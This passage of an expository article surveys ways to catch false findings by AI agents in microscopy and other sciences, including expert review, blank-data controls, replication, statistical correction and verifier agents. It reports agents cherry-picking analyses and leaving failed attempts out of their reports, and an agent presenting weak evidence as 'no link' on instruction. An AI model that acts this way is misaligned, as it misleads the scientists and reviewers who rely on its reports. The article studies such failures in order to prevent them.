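$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}}$$

After 20 votes on 10 starting loops, the model began to vote on the expert's behalf. For each new loop, it found the most similar earlier loop and voted as if the two were the same. Each run had 50 more steps, with three votes per step. The expert checked the model's votes in batches of 15 or 30 and reversed any that seemed wrong.

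On average, the expert reversed 16–25% of the votes. The share was higher at the start and jumped whenever the search reached an unfamiliar kind of loop. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the model was accurate at least 75% of the time and reduced human voting by at least 75%. However, the expert still had to look at every vote to decide which to reverse, so the reduction in work was smaller than that figure suggests.

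The accuracy figure treats the override rate as an error rate, which would be right only if the expert reversed every wrong vote and no right ones. Suppose 20 of the model's 100 votes are wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong votes reversed | Right votes reversed | Override rate | Votes wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Fallible | 12 | 8 | 20% | 16 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20 |

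The perfect and fallible reviewers have the same override rate, although the perfect reviewer removes every error and the fallible one removes hardly any on balance. A low rate can mean that the model is good or that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. In this experiment, it isn't clear what would count as a wrong vote, because each vote was a preference for one loop over another and there was no independent record of which was better.

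One result does bear on false findings. In one of the two film datasets, the point with the largest calculated loop area had a noisy loop, and the expert's votes led the search to a cleaner one elsewhere. An algorithm that maximised area alone would have ranked the noisy loop first. The expert therefore caught a problem that the loop area did not show, but the researchers who judged the second loop to be better were the ones who had asked for clean loops.

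### Steering the microscope

An expert can also intervene earlier, by changing what the algorithm looks for. Pratiush, Roccapriore and colleagues (2025), in *Building workflows for an interactive human-in-the-loop automated experiment (hAE) in STEM-EELS*, developed this approach for an electron microscope that records energy-loss spectra. Their algorithm learns how the spectrum at a point relates to the small patch of image around it, then chooses where to record the next one. A human operator watches its progress and can change three main settings:

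- the feature of the spectrum that the search tries to maximise, such as the signal within a certain range of energies;
- the search policy, which determines how far the algorithm favours unexplored places over promising ones;
- the size of the image patches.

Pratiush and colleagues tested many combinations by replaying the search on recorded data from indium oxide nanoparticles. They measured how uncertain the model was about its predictions and how far the measurement point travelled during each run. Some runs got stuck in the empty space around the particles, where the signal they were looking for was not expected.

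The best settings differed between the two measures. The run that explored the particles successfully had the highest uncertainty in the comparison. It travelled 1,642 units, while a run that got stuck travelled 2,495, so an operator couldn't recognise a good search from the distance alone.

The experiment by Pratiush and colleagues showed that an operator's changes redirect the next measurement. It did not compare runs with and without an operator, and its searches produced spectra rather than claims, so there were no false findings to count. An operator could also add false findings by moving the energy range after seeing the first spectra, because that means choosing the analysis after seeing the data, which is as risky for a person as for an agent.

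*Synergizing Human Expertise and AI Efficiency with Language Model for Microscopy Operation* (Liu, Checa and Vasudevan, 2024) is an early report of researchers correcting a language model at the microscope. They asked GPT-4 for a script that would apply a voltage pulse at particular places on a sample. The script used one command to both move the tip and apply the pulse, but their software needed two. GPT-4 wrote a correct script once they explained this. The paper gives examples of such corrections but no error rate, and the mistakes were in operating the instrument, not in interpreting its data.

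### Twelve people and three levels of autonomy

*HiLSVA* (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026) comes closer to a test of review because it varied the amount of human involvement with an agent that turns scientific data into pictures. The 12 participants were three visualisation experts, four scientists from other fields and five novices. The data were a CT scan of a foot and simulations of a hurricane, a tornado and a flame, with no microscopy.

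Each participant did the first three tasks in three different modes. In full autonomy, the agent worked with minimal intervention. In half autonomy, the participant could guide it. In the mixed-initiative mode, the agent could also ask for help when it was uncertain and use what it had learned from earlier feedback. Participants then chose a mode for the fourth task.

| Mode | Average time per task | Participants who chose it for the last task |
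|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 9.8 minutes | 7 |
| Half autonomy | 11.7 minutes | 2 |
| Mixed-initiative | 13.5 minutes | 3 |

More involvement seemed to take longer, but with so few people the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

Participants also answered 12 questions about what the pictures showed and averaged 11.75 correct. Ai and colleagues don't divide this score by mode, but three wrong answers out of 144 are too few to show a difference between modes. They also found no invented data in the session logs. If the agent made almost no errors, human oversight had little to remove, so a test of review needs an agent that makes mistakes.

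Participants rated the ability to review and approve the agent's actions 4.75 out of 5 on average, yet most gave it up when they could. Five of the seven experts and scientists chose full autonomy for the agent, compared with two of the five novices. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the people best able to check an agent may be among the first to stop checking, so a laboratory that offers a review mode can't assume that its experts will use it.

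### Evidence from other fields

Outside microscopy, *GUIDE* (2026) tested what happens when oversight is removed from an AI system that helps update clinical guidelines. The system still found 92.6% of the relevant literature, but it applied the inclusion criteria poorly and let in many irrelevant articles. Irrelevant articles are a kind of false positive, but the experiment doesn't show whether the human expert had been keeping them out, because it removed the expert, an AI reviewer and an AI assistant all at once.

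*A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026) reports a more direct form of review. Experts judged 60 generated claims about anatomical measurements from MRI scans and decided that most needed minor or major revision. Adding a qualification to a claim can correct an over-interpretation. But the published counts record the experts' decisions, and measuring how many claims were false before and after revision would require another way to establish which were true.

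Experts' decisions are a poor substitute for the truth. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors (29%). If experts caught the same share of an agent's false flags, the false share in the earlier example with 200 candidates would fall only from 54% to 48%. The survey also describes a comparison in which an agent's audit of 340 statistical claims agreed with a human audit on 86% of them. A third check of the disagreements found errors in both audits.

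*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) has the closest design to the missing trial of whether expert review reduces false findings. It asks machine-learning researchers to find errors in a paper written by an AI agent. One group gets help from a second agent that audits the paper, while the other can search the code by keyword but can't use AI. Because both groups review the paper, the comparison tests whether AI makes human reviewers better, but not how many false findings human review removes.

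*DiscoveryAgent* describes a separate test in which researchers took 50 claims from each of three AI systems, deliberately corrupted 25 of them using eight kinds of corruption, and asked AI auditors to find the corrupted ones. Because the researchers planted the errors, they knew which claims the auditors should flag. The same method would work with human reviewers and microscopy claims. However, a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than one an agent makes itself and supports with a plausible explanation.

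### A trial that would answer the question

To measure how expert review affects a microscopy agent's false findings, researchers would need data with known answers, including some in which the feature of interest is absent. One possible trial would use 400 datasets, half with a particular feature, such as a second phase, and half without it. The datasets without it could still show other features, because no real crystal is featureless.

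The contents of simulated images would be known exactly, but the images would include only the kinds of noise and artefact that someone thought to simulate. Real samples should therefore make up a good part of the set, and a second technique should confirm what they contain. To obtain images with known artefacts, an experimenter could scan a surface with a good tip to establish what is there, then scan it again with a damaged tip and use the second scan in the trial.

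The trial needs at least three arms:

| Arm | How the final findings are produced |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | The agent analyses the data and nobody checks its report |
| Expert alone | An expert analyses the same data with ordinary software |
| Agent and expert | An expert reviews the agent's report and strikes out or corrects claims |

The first and third arms should use the same saved reports from the agent, so that any difference between them comes from the expert. The expert-alone arm would detect automation bias. If experts accept a false vacancy in the agent's report more often than they report one themselves, the report is misleading them.

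In the third arm, the expert could also send the agent comments and let it revise its report. Scoring the report before and after that revision would separate the value of the expert's veto from that of the feedback. A fourth arm, in which the agent is told only to check its work again, would answer the question that the nanocube example leaves open.

Reviewers should not know which datasets are blank, or how many. The people who score the claims should know the right answers but not which arm of the trial each claim came from. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes useful precautions for a planned pilot study in which 50 students review manuscripts. Each student completes a first review, which the researchers lock before a concealed random sequence assigns the student to human or AI feedback. Assessors score the reports with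 any clues to the student's group removed. A microscopy trial could adapt the locked review by having experts write a short description of the image before they see the agent's report. Some experts should skip this step, to show whether it helps.

The trial should measure three main outcomes: the false discovery rate (the share of the final claims that are false), sensitivity (the share of the real features that the final claims include), and review time. It has to report both the false discovery rate and sensitivity, because a reviewer who rejects every claim removes the true findings along with the false ones. Since the false discovery rate depends on how many of the datasets are blank, the researchers should also report the number of false claims per blank dataset, which a laboratory can apply to its own mix of samples.

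*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) shows that recording how experts review an agent's findings is practical. Two reviewers independently checked 507 findings an agent had collected about the impact of scholars' research. The researchers recorded which findings both reviewers accepted or edited, why they rejected others, what they added and how long they took. For microscopy, the reasons for rejection would be especially useful because they would show whether experts catch artefacts or mostly catch noise and clumsy wording.

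The number of datasets matters because review can be tested only on the errors the agent makes. If the agent reports a false feature in 30% of blank datasets, within the range Liu found for forecasting agents, 60 blanks would yield 18 false claims. Experts who caught nine of them would have a measured catch rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 26% to 74%. In the 200-candidate example, a 26% catch rate leaves 49% of the accepted findings false and a 74% rate leaves 26% false, so the trial would show very little about how much review helps. With 200 blanks and 60 false claims, the range around the same measured rate would narrow to 37–63%, or somewhat wider after accounting for each expert making many of the decisions.

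A trial of this size is feasible. The two arms with experts would need 800 readings in total. Twenty microscopists could each do 40, half with the agent's report and half without, and never see the same dataset twice. At 10 minutes per reading, each microscopist would spend just under seven hours.

Experts at a real microscope can scan the area again or rotate the sample, so a trial based on finished images would underestimate what they can do. The organisers could record extra scans in advance and release them to the experts or the agent on request, much as Cai and colleagues' virtual instruments return recorded values. Each request would count towards the review time.

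Another problem is that the agent would be out of date by the time the results appeared. If the organisers kept the datasets private, they could run each new agent on them without recruiting anyone. But they would need to retest periodically how often experts catch errors, because the errors a better agent still makes may also be the hardest for experts to see.

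## Checks that do not depend on the expert's eye

A laboratory can test an agent's findings without relying on someone to spot artefacts by eye. It can run the agent on empty data, repeat the measurement, or calculate what the claimed structure should look like. An expert still has to set up most of these checks and work out what a failure means.

### Negative controls

To run a negative control, the laboratory gives the agent data without the feature of interest, along with the usual prompt and tools, and counts the false reports.

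The control has to cover the whole pipeline, including any step where the agent picks the best of several results. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that a narrower control underestimates the false-alarm rate. In their illustrative example, testing a single analysis would give a rate of 2%, but picking the best of 20 analyses raises the actual rate to 33%.

The choice of empty data determines which errors can show up:

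| Source of the blank data | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A region of a real sample without the feature | Noise, and artefacts that affect the whole image | Artefacts that occur only in other places, such as grain boundaries |
| A simulated perfect crystal with added noise | Loose thresholds, misleading filters, leading prompts | Any artefact that nobody simulated |
| Real data with the pixels or spectra shuffled | A tendency to report something whatever the data | Drift, double tips and other patterns that shuffling destroys |

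A clean result on a few blanks is weak evidence. If the agent reports nothing in $n$ independent blanks, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 blanks, the upper bound on the agent's false-feature rate is about 10%, so it could still report a false feature in one of every ten empty images. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 blanks. Thirty crops from one image don't count as 30 blanks, because they share the same tip, focus and drift.

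Rewolinski and colleagues ran a shuffled-data control on a coding agent. The agent sometimes answered with a strong yes even though they had removed every relationship from the data.

Comparing the agent's answers on real and shuffled data was more informative than its answers on real data alone. On two of the datasets, the agent's average answers on real data were almost the same, 53.5 and 55.8 on the scale from 0 to 100. But the overlap between its answers on real and shuffled data, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical, was 0.10 for the first dataset and 0.28 for the second. Rewolinski and colleagues accepted only the agent's yes on the first dataset as grounded in the data. Most of their verdicts stopped changing within five runs.

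The small changes between runs included renaming the variables. A microscopist could similarly give the agent blank images of MoS₂ with and without the material's name, to see how many false defects the name alone produces.

An expert has to choose the blanks and vouch for them, which is harder for some claims than others. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that a clean control is sometimes impossible to build. The blank also has to match the claim. Testing an agent on a perfect crystal can show whether it invents dim sites, but not whether it mistakes oxygen atoms for vacancies. Checking for that mistake requires a sample with oxygen in the sulfur positions and no vacancies.

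### Replication

The easiest replication uses data the laboratory already has. If the microscope recorded an image as a series of quick frames, the agent can search half of the frames for dim columns and then test only those columns in the other half. It can change its filters any number of times during the search, because the noise in the second half does not influence those choices.

Splitting the data makes each half noisier. In the earlier image of 10,000 sulfur columns, with 50 real vacancies and 10% noise, each half has about 14% noise.

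| Procedure | Real vacancies found | False vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, threshold of 3 standard deviations | 49 | 13.5 |
| Whole image, threshold of 4 standard deviations | 42 | 0.3 |
| Search one half at 3, confirm in the other at 2 | 33 | 0.3 |

A stricter threshold on the whole image finds more real vacancies than splitting does, with the same number of false ones. But the 0.3 in that row is correct only if the agent fixed its analysis in advance and the noise follows a bell curve. Splitting is better when an agent has been exploring the data, because its search can't bias the test on the second half.

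Both halves contain the same artefacts, however. To expose an artefact, the experimenter has to change whatever produces it:

| What the experimenter does | What it exposes | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the scan | Noise and brief glitches | Steady artefacts |
| Rotates the scan direction | Distortion from steady drift | A double tip |
| Changes the tip | Duplicates and shapes that the tip produced | Dirt or damage on the sample |
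| Uses a second technique | Faults specific to the first instrument | Dirt or damage that affects both measurements |

The artifact from a double tip persists when the scan direction changes because the tip's two points keep the same orientation relative to the sample. Rotating the sample would reveal the artifact. An expert has to know such details to judge whether a second measurement is independent of the first.

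There are no comparable figures for microscopy agents, but Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, tested replication and several other checks in brain imaging. In their system, a language model writes an analysis plan, software locks the plan before computing any results, and five fixed rules decide whether to report the finding. Under the strictest standard, a finding must:

- survive correction for every test the agent ran;
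- account for measured differences between scanners and sites;
- come from a study large enough to detect a modest effect;
- hold up in at least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses;
- appear again in a separate group of people.

Wei and colleagues tested the system on 150 deliberately flawed claims. For example, one group in a comparison might come mostly from one hospital and the other group from another, so that a difference between scanners looks like a difference between brains. Language-model judges and simpler rules accepted 23–38% of the flawed claims. The system accepted at most 3%, and none under its strictest standard.

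The flaws closely matched the rules, so these results don't show how the system would handle a flaw that nobody anticipated. A more independent test used 70 claims, some supported by the published literature and some not. The strictest standard accepted 41% of the supported claims and 11% of the unsupported ones. A language-model judge also accepted 41% of the supported claims, but it accepted 21% of the unsupported ones, a difference of only four claims against two. The replication rule seems to have mattered most, because removing it raised the acceptance rate for unsupported claims by 26 percentage points.

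### Simulating the claimed structure

In forward simulation, software models the claimed structure, calculates the image or spectrum the instrument would record from it, and compares the result with the measurement. It then does the same for each rival structure. If the claimed structure fits no better than a rival, the data don't support the claim over that rival.

The rough brightness rule used earlier predicts that a dim site in MoS₂ will have 50% of normal brightness if it is a vacancy and 62.5% if it holds an oxygen atom. With 10% noise, software that chose the closer prediction would misidentify a single site about 27% of the time. Averaging 16 sites of the same kind would reduce the noise to 2.5% and the error rate to about 0.6%.

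The agent should measure the sites in a second scan, not the one it used to find them. If it picked them for being dim, noise will have made some look dimmer in the first scan than they are, which biases the result towards a vacancy. The simulation can also be wrong. For instance, if brightness scales with atomic number to the power of 1.7 instead of 2, the prediction for oxygen rises from 62.5% to about 65%.

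This check works best when the claimed structure predicts something that the agent didn't use to make the claim. The predicted structure of A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ should have produced an extra diffraction peak near 21 degrees, and the absence of that peak was strong evidence against the claim. Simulations can also show that an image can't distinguish between possible structures, as when a simulated vacancy, oxygen atom and hydrogen atom all matched Barja and colleagues' scanning probe images.

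The main weakness is that the software can compare only the structures someone gives it. An expert is most useful here for suggesting alternatives, including artefacts. For example, if the proposed structure is a surface covered in paired molecules, the expert could suggest comparing it with a simulated double tip moving over an ordinary surface.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

When an agent tests many features, the laboratory can limit the expected share of false ones with a procedure that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The agent sorts its $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and chooses an acceptable false discovery rate $q$. It then finds the largest rank $i$ for which

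$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

and accepts that finding and every finding with a smaller p-value. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.045, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9:

| Rank | p-value | Limit for a 10% rate | Limit for a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
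| 6 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.030 |

The other four p-values are also above their limits. The agent accepts five findings at a 10% rate and three at a 5% rate. These rates are averages over many such lists, so any one list can exceed them. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of related tests.

The answer depends on counting every test the agent ran. If it had run 40 tests, and the 30 it left out all had p-values above 0.1, it should accept only two findings at the 10% rate instead of five.

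Many of an agent's claims have no valid p-value to put into the procedure. A p-value requires a precise statement of what the data would look like if the claim were false. If the claim is that certain columns are dimmer than the others, the statement is that they are no dimmer. The claim that a film shows phase segregation has no single statement of this kind, because strain, thickness or the tip might produce the same map. The agent also has to choose the test before it sees the data, and the test has to allow for errors that neighbouring pixels share. A language model that comments on the most striking feature of a plot has met none of these conditions.

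Even a valid p-value usually measures only whether noise could explain a pattern. The false oxygen signal in the earlier background example was nearly eight standard deviations above zero, so it would pass at any reasonable error rate. An expert still has to decide whether such a signal comes from oxygen.

### Agents that try to falsify a hypothesis

In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to extend this kind of statistical control to hypotheses written in ordinary language. Their system, POPPER, is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories.

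One agent works out something that should be measurable if the hypothesis is true and designs a test for it. To avoid choosing a test to suit the data, this agent sees only descriptions of the available datasets. A language model then checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent runs it and calculates a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 if there is no real effect. In the published example, the conversion is equivalent to

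$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10. If every p-value is valid and every test is relevant, the chance of accepting a false hypothesis is at most 10%, however many tests the agents run.

In that example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to signal one another. The first test gave a p-value of 1, so the total fell to 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, which appears to have halved the total again. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047, which raised the total to 30.78.

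Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses, using shuffled data to create false ones. Running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, POPPER accepted 8–10% of the false hypotheses and 58–64% of the true ones. Nine computational biologists had similar error rates on one of the sets but took almost ten times as long.

The guarantee depended heavily on the relevance check and the model. Without the relevance check, the false acceptance rate rose to between 13% and 34%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate reached 78% on one set. Huang and colleagues found that the most common cause of POPPER's failures was a misinterpreted p-value (36%).

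An error rate of 8% per hypothesis can still produce mostly false findings. If POPPER performed equally well on the 200 candidate features used earlier, of which 10 are real, it would accept about 6 real features and 16 false ones. Huang and colleagues leave controlling the false discovery rate to future work. Shuffling removes artefacts along with real effects, so their tests don't show how often POPPER would accept an artefact. A laboratory that used it for microscopy would need an expert to check that each test could fail if the feature were an artefact.

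### Setting aside data that the model can't explain

A laboratory can keep some errors out of its claims. For example, the gate that Yongtao Liu described to Oak Ridge National Laboratory sets aside measurements that don't fit the model's assumptions.

In March 2026, Chowdhury and colleagues, including Liu, reported a test of a quality gate. They used piezoresponse measurements, in which a voltage on the microscope's tip makes a thin film of lead titanate expand and contract. At each voltage, the response should have a single resonance, like a weight bouncing on a spring. The software fits a single-resonance curve to the data and uses the average R² as a quality score. It then predicts the score for unmeasured places, and the gate excludes those predicted to fall below a threshold.

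The researchers had 1,225 pairs of image patches and response curves, and added noise to the curves in about 30% of them, all in one area. The algorithm had to learn to predict curves from images, and in a separate task, images from curves. These are its average squared errors after the last round, measured on clean data over 30 trials:

| How the algorithm chose new points | Predicting curves | Predicting images |
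|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0355 | 0.0256 |
| Where it expected the largest errors | 0.0394 | 0.0298 |
| Where it expected the largest errors, with an extra training task | 0.0365 | 0.0311 |
| With the quality gate | 0.0307 | 0.0208 |

Without a gate, looking for large errors was worse than choosing at random because the noisy area was hard to predict. The gate reduced that strategy's error by 22% for curves and 30% for images.

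The gate worked well with a threshold of 0.30, the value used in the main test, and also with 0.22 and 0.42. At 0.82, it excluded so much useful data that the errors rose to 0.0473 and 0.0506, far worse than choosing at random.

Chowdhury and colleagues also ran the gate on a working microscope, with an expert adjusting the threshold during the experiment. They compared three regions scanned with the gate to three scanned at random. The gated scans gave cleaner curves with stronger switching, but they had no known answer to check the curves against. They couldn't scan the same region both ways because the voltages change the film.

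The published gate differs from Liu's description because it steers the microscope away from places with low predicted quality, so nobody reviews what might be there. A place where the film truly responds weakly, or has two resonances, could get a low score and be left out of the experiment. A laboratory looking for surprises should measure some of the rejected places and have an expert examine the results. The gate also can't catch an artefact that fits the expected shape, and Chowdhury and colleagues say that drift and distortion need further work.

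### Verifier agents

A verifier agent reviews another agent's work, and its usefulness depends on what it can examine. In a genetics project, *DiscoveryAgent* used audit agents that could investigate the analysis itself. They found that the main agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated every gene beginning with "CD" as related. This mistake undermined the conclusion of one round of the project, and a reviewer who read only that conclusion could easily have missed it.

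A second AI agent that checks only the finished report might catch a contradiction, but it has no new evidence about the sample. If both agents use similar models, the second may also accept the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose a judge approves 95% of an agent's real findings and 90% of its false ones, because both kinds are well written. In the 200-candidate example, the judge would approve 7.6 real findings and 8.6 false ones, so the false share would fall only from 54% to 53%.

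*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found that many reports passed a review of their methods even though the agents had selected analyses that favoured a particular conclusion. Each analysis could be defensible on its own, and the final report didn't reveal the selection. The verifier therefore needs a log of the attempts that the first agent left out of its report.

Access to the relevant information doesn't always make an AI reviewer reliable. Wei and colleagues gave language-model judges figures showing that the groups in a comparison came from different sites, and the judges still accepted most of the findings with that flaw. Rewolinski and colleagues had a supervising agent read another agent's code and answers, then predict how often a repeat analysis would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

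A verifier is more useful if it can run a new test, such as repeating the analysis on the second half of the frames, trying the pipeline on blank images or requesting another scan. Kamitani and Shirakawa also recommend giving it reference answers or outside data that the first agent can't influence, and building it on a different family of models from the first agent's. The expert then has to decide which new evidence would be worth collecting.

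### The proposal to require adversarial experiments

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* proposes that every claim include attempts to refute it. An agent that produces a finding from existing data would also have to look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to refute the finding. Scientists would treat the finding as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. Journals would ask for an analysis that reviewers can run, and reviewers could use their own agents to look for flaws in it.

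To show why this is needed, the paper gave two agents the same American health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible methods:

| Instruction | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
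| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The agents' results conflict less than their conclusions. The second agent's interval is wide enough to include the first agent's estimate, so the second agent presented weak evidence as evidence of no link.

The paper argues that serious attempts at refutation used to take too much work to require, but that agents can now make them with almost no effort. This is convincing for extra analyses, which an agent can run overnight, but less so for the experiments that the paper considers decisive. An agent can design a scan with a new tip in seconds, but someone still has to carry it out. If each such experiment took two hours, testing the 17.5 flagged features in the 200-candidate example would take 35 hours. The paper criticises POPPER on similar grounds, since its "experiments" have so far been analyses of existing databases.

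Strict requirements also discard real findings. If a real feature has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing all of them. Wei and colleagues' strictest standard withheld 59% of the claims that the literature supported. Of those withheld claims, 87% failed to replicate in the second dataset. Some may have been false, but others may have failed because the second dataset was too small or too different. In a separate run, only 25% of the claims that had passed all five rules did so again on fresh data.

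An agent told to refute a claim can also over-interpret the data. The second vitamin D agent was in effect such a critic, and it chose an analysis that gave the result it was told to get. A laboratory can guard against this by deciding on the test, and what result would refute the claim, before the critic sees the data. For the disputed vacancy in MoS₂, the agents and the expert could agree in advance on one measurement that should give clearly different results for a missing atom and an oxygen atom.
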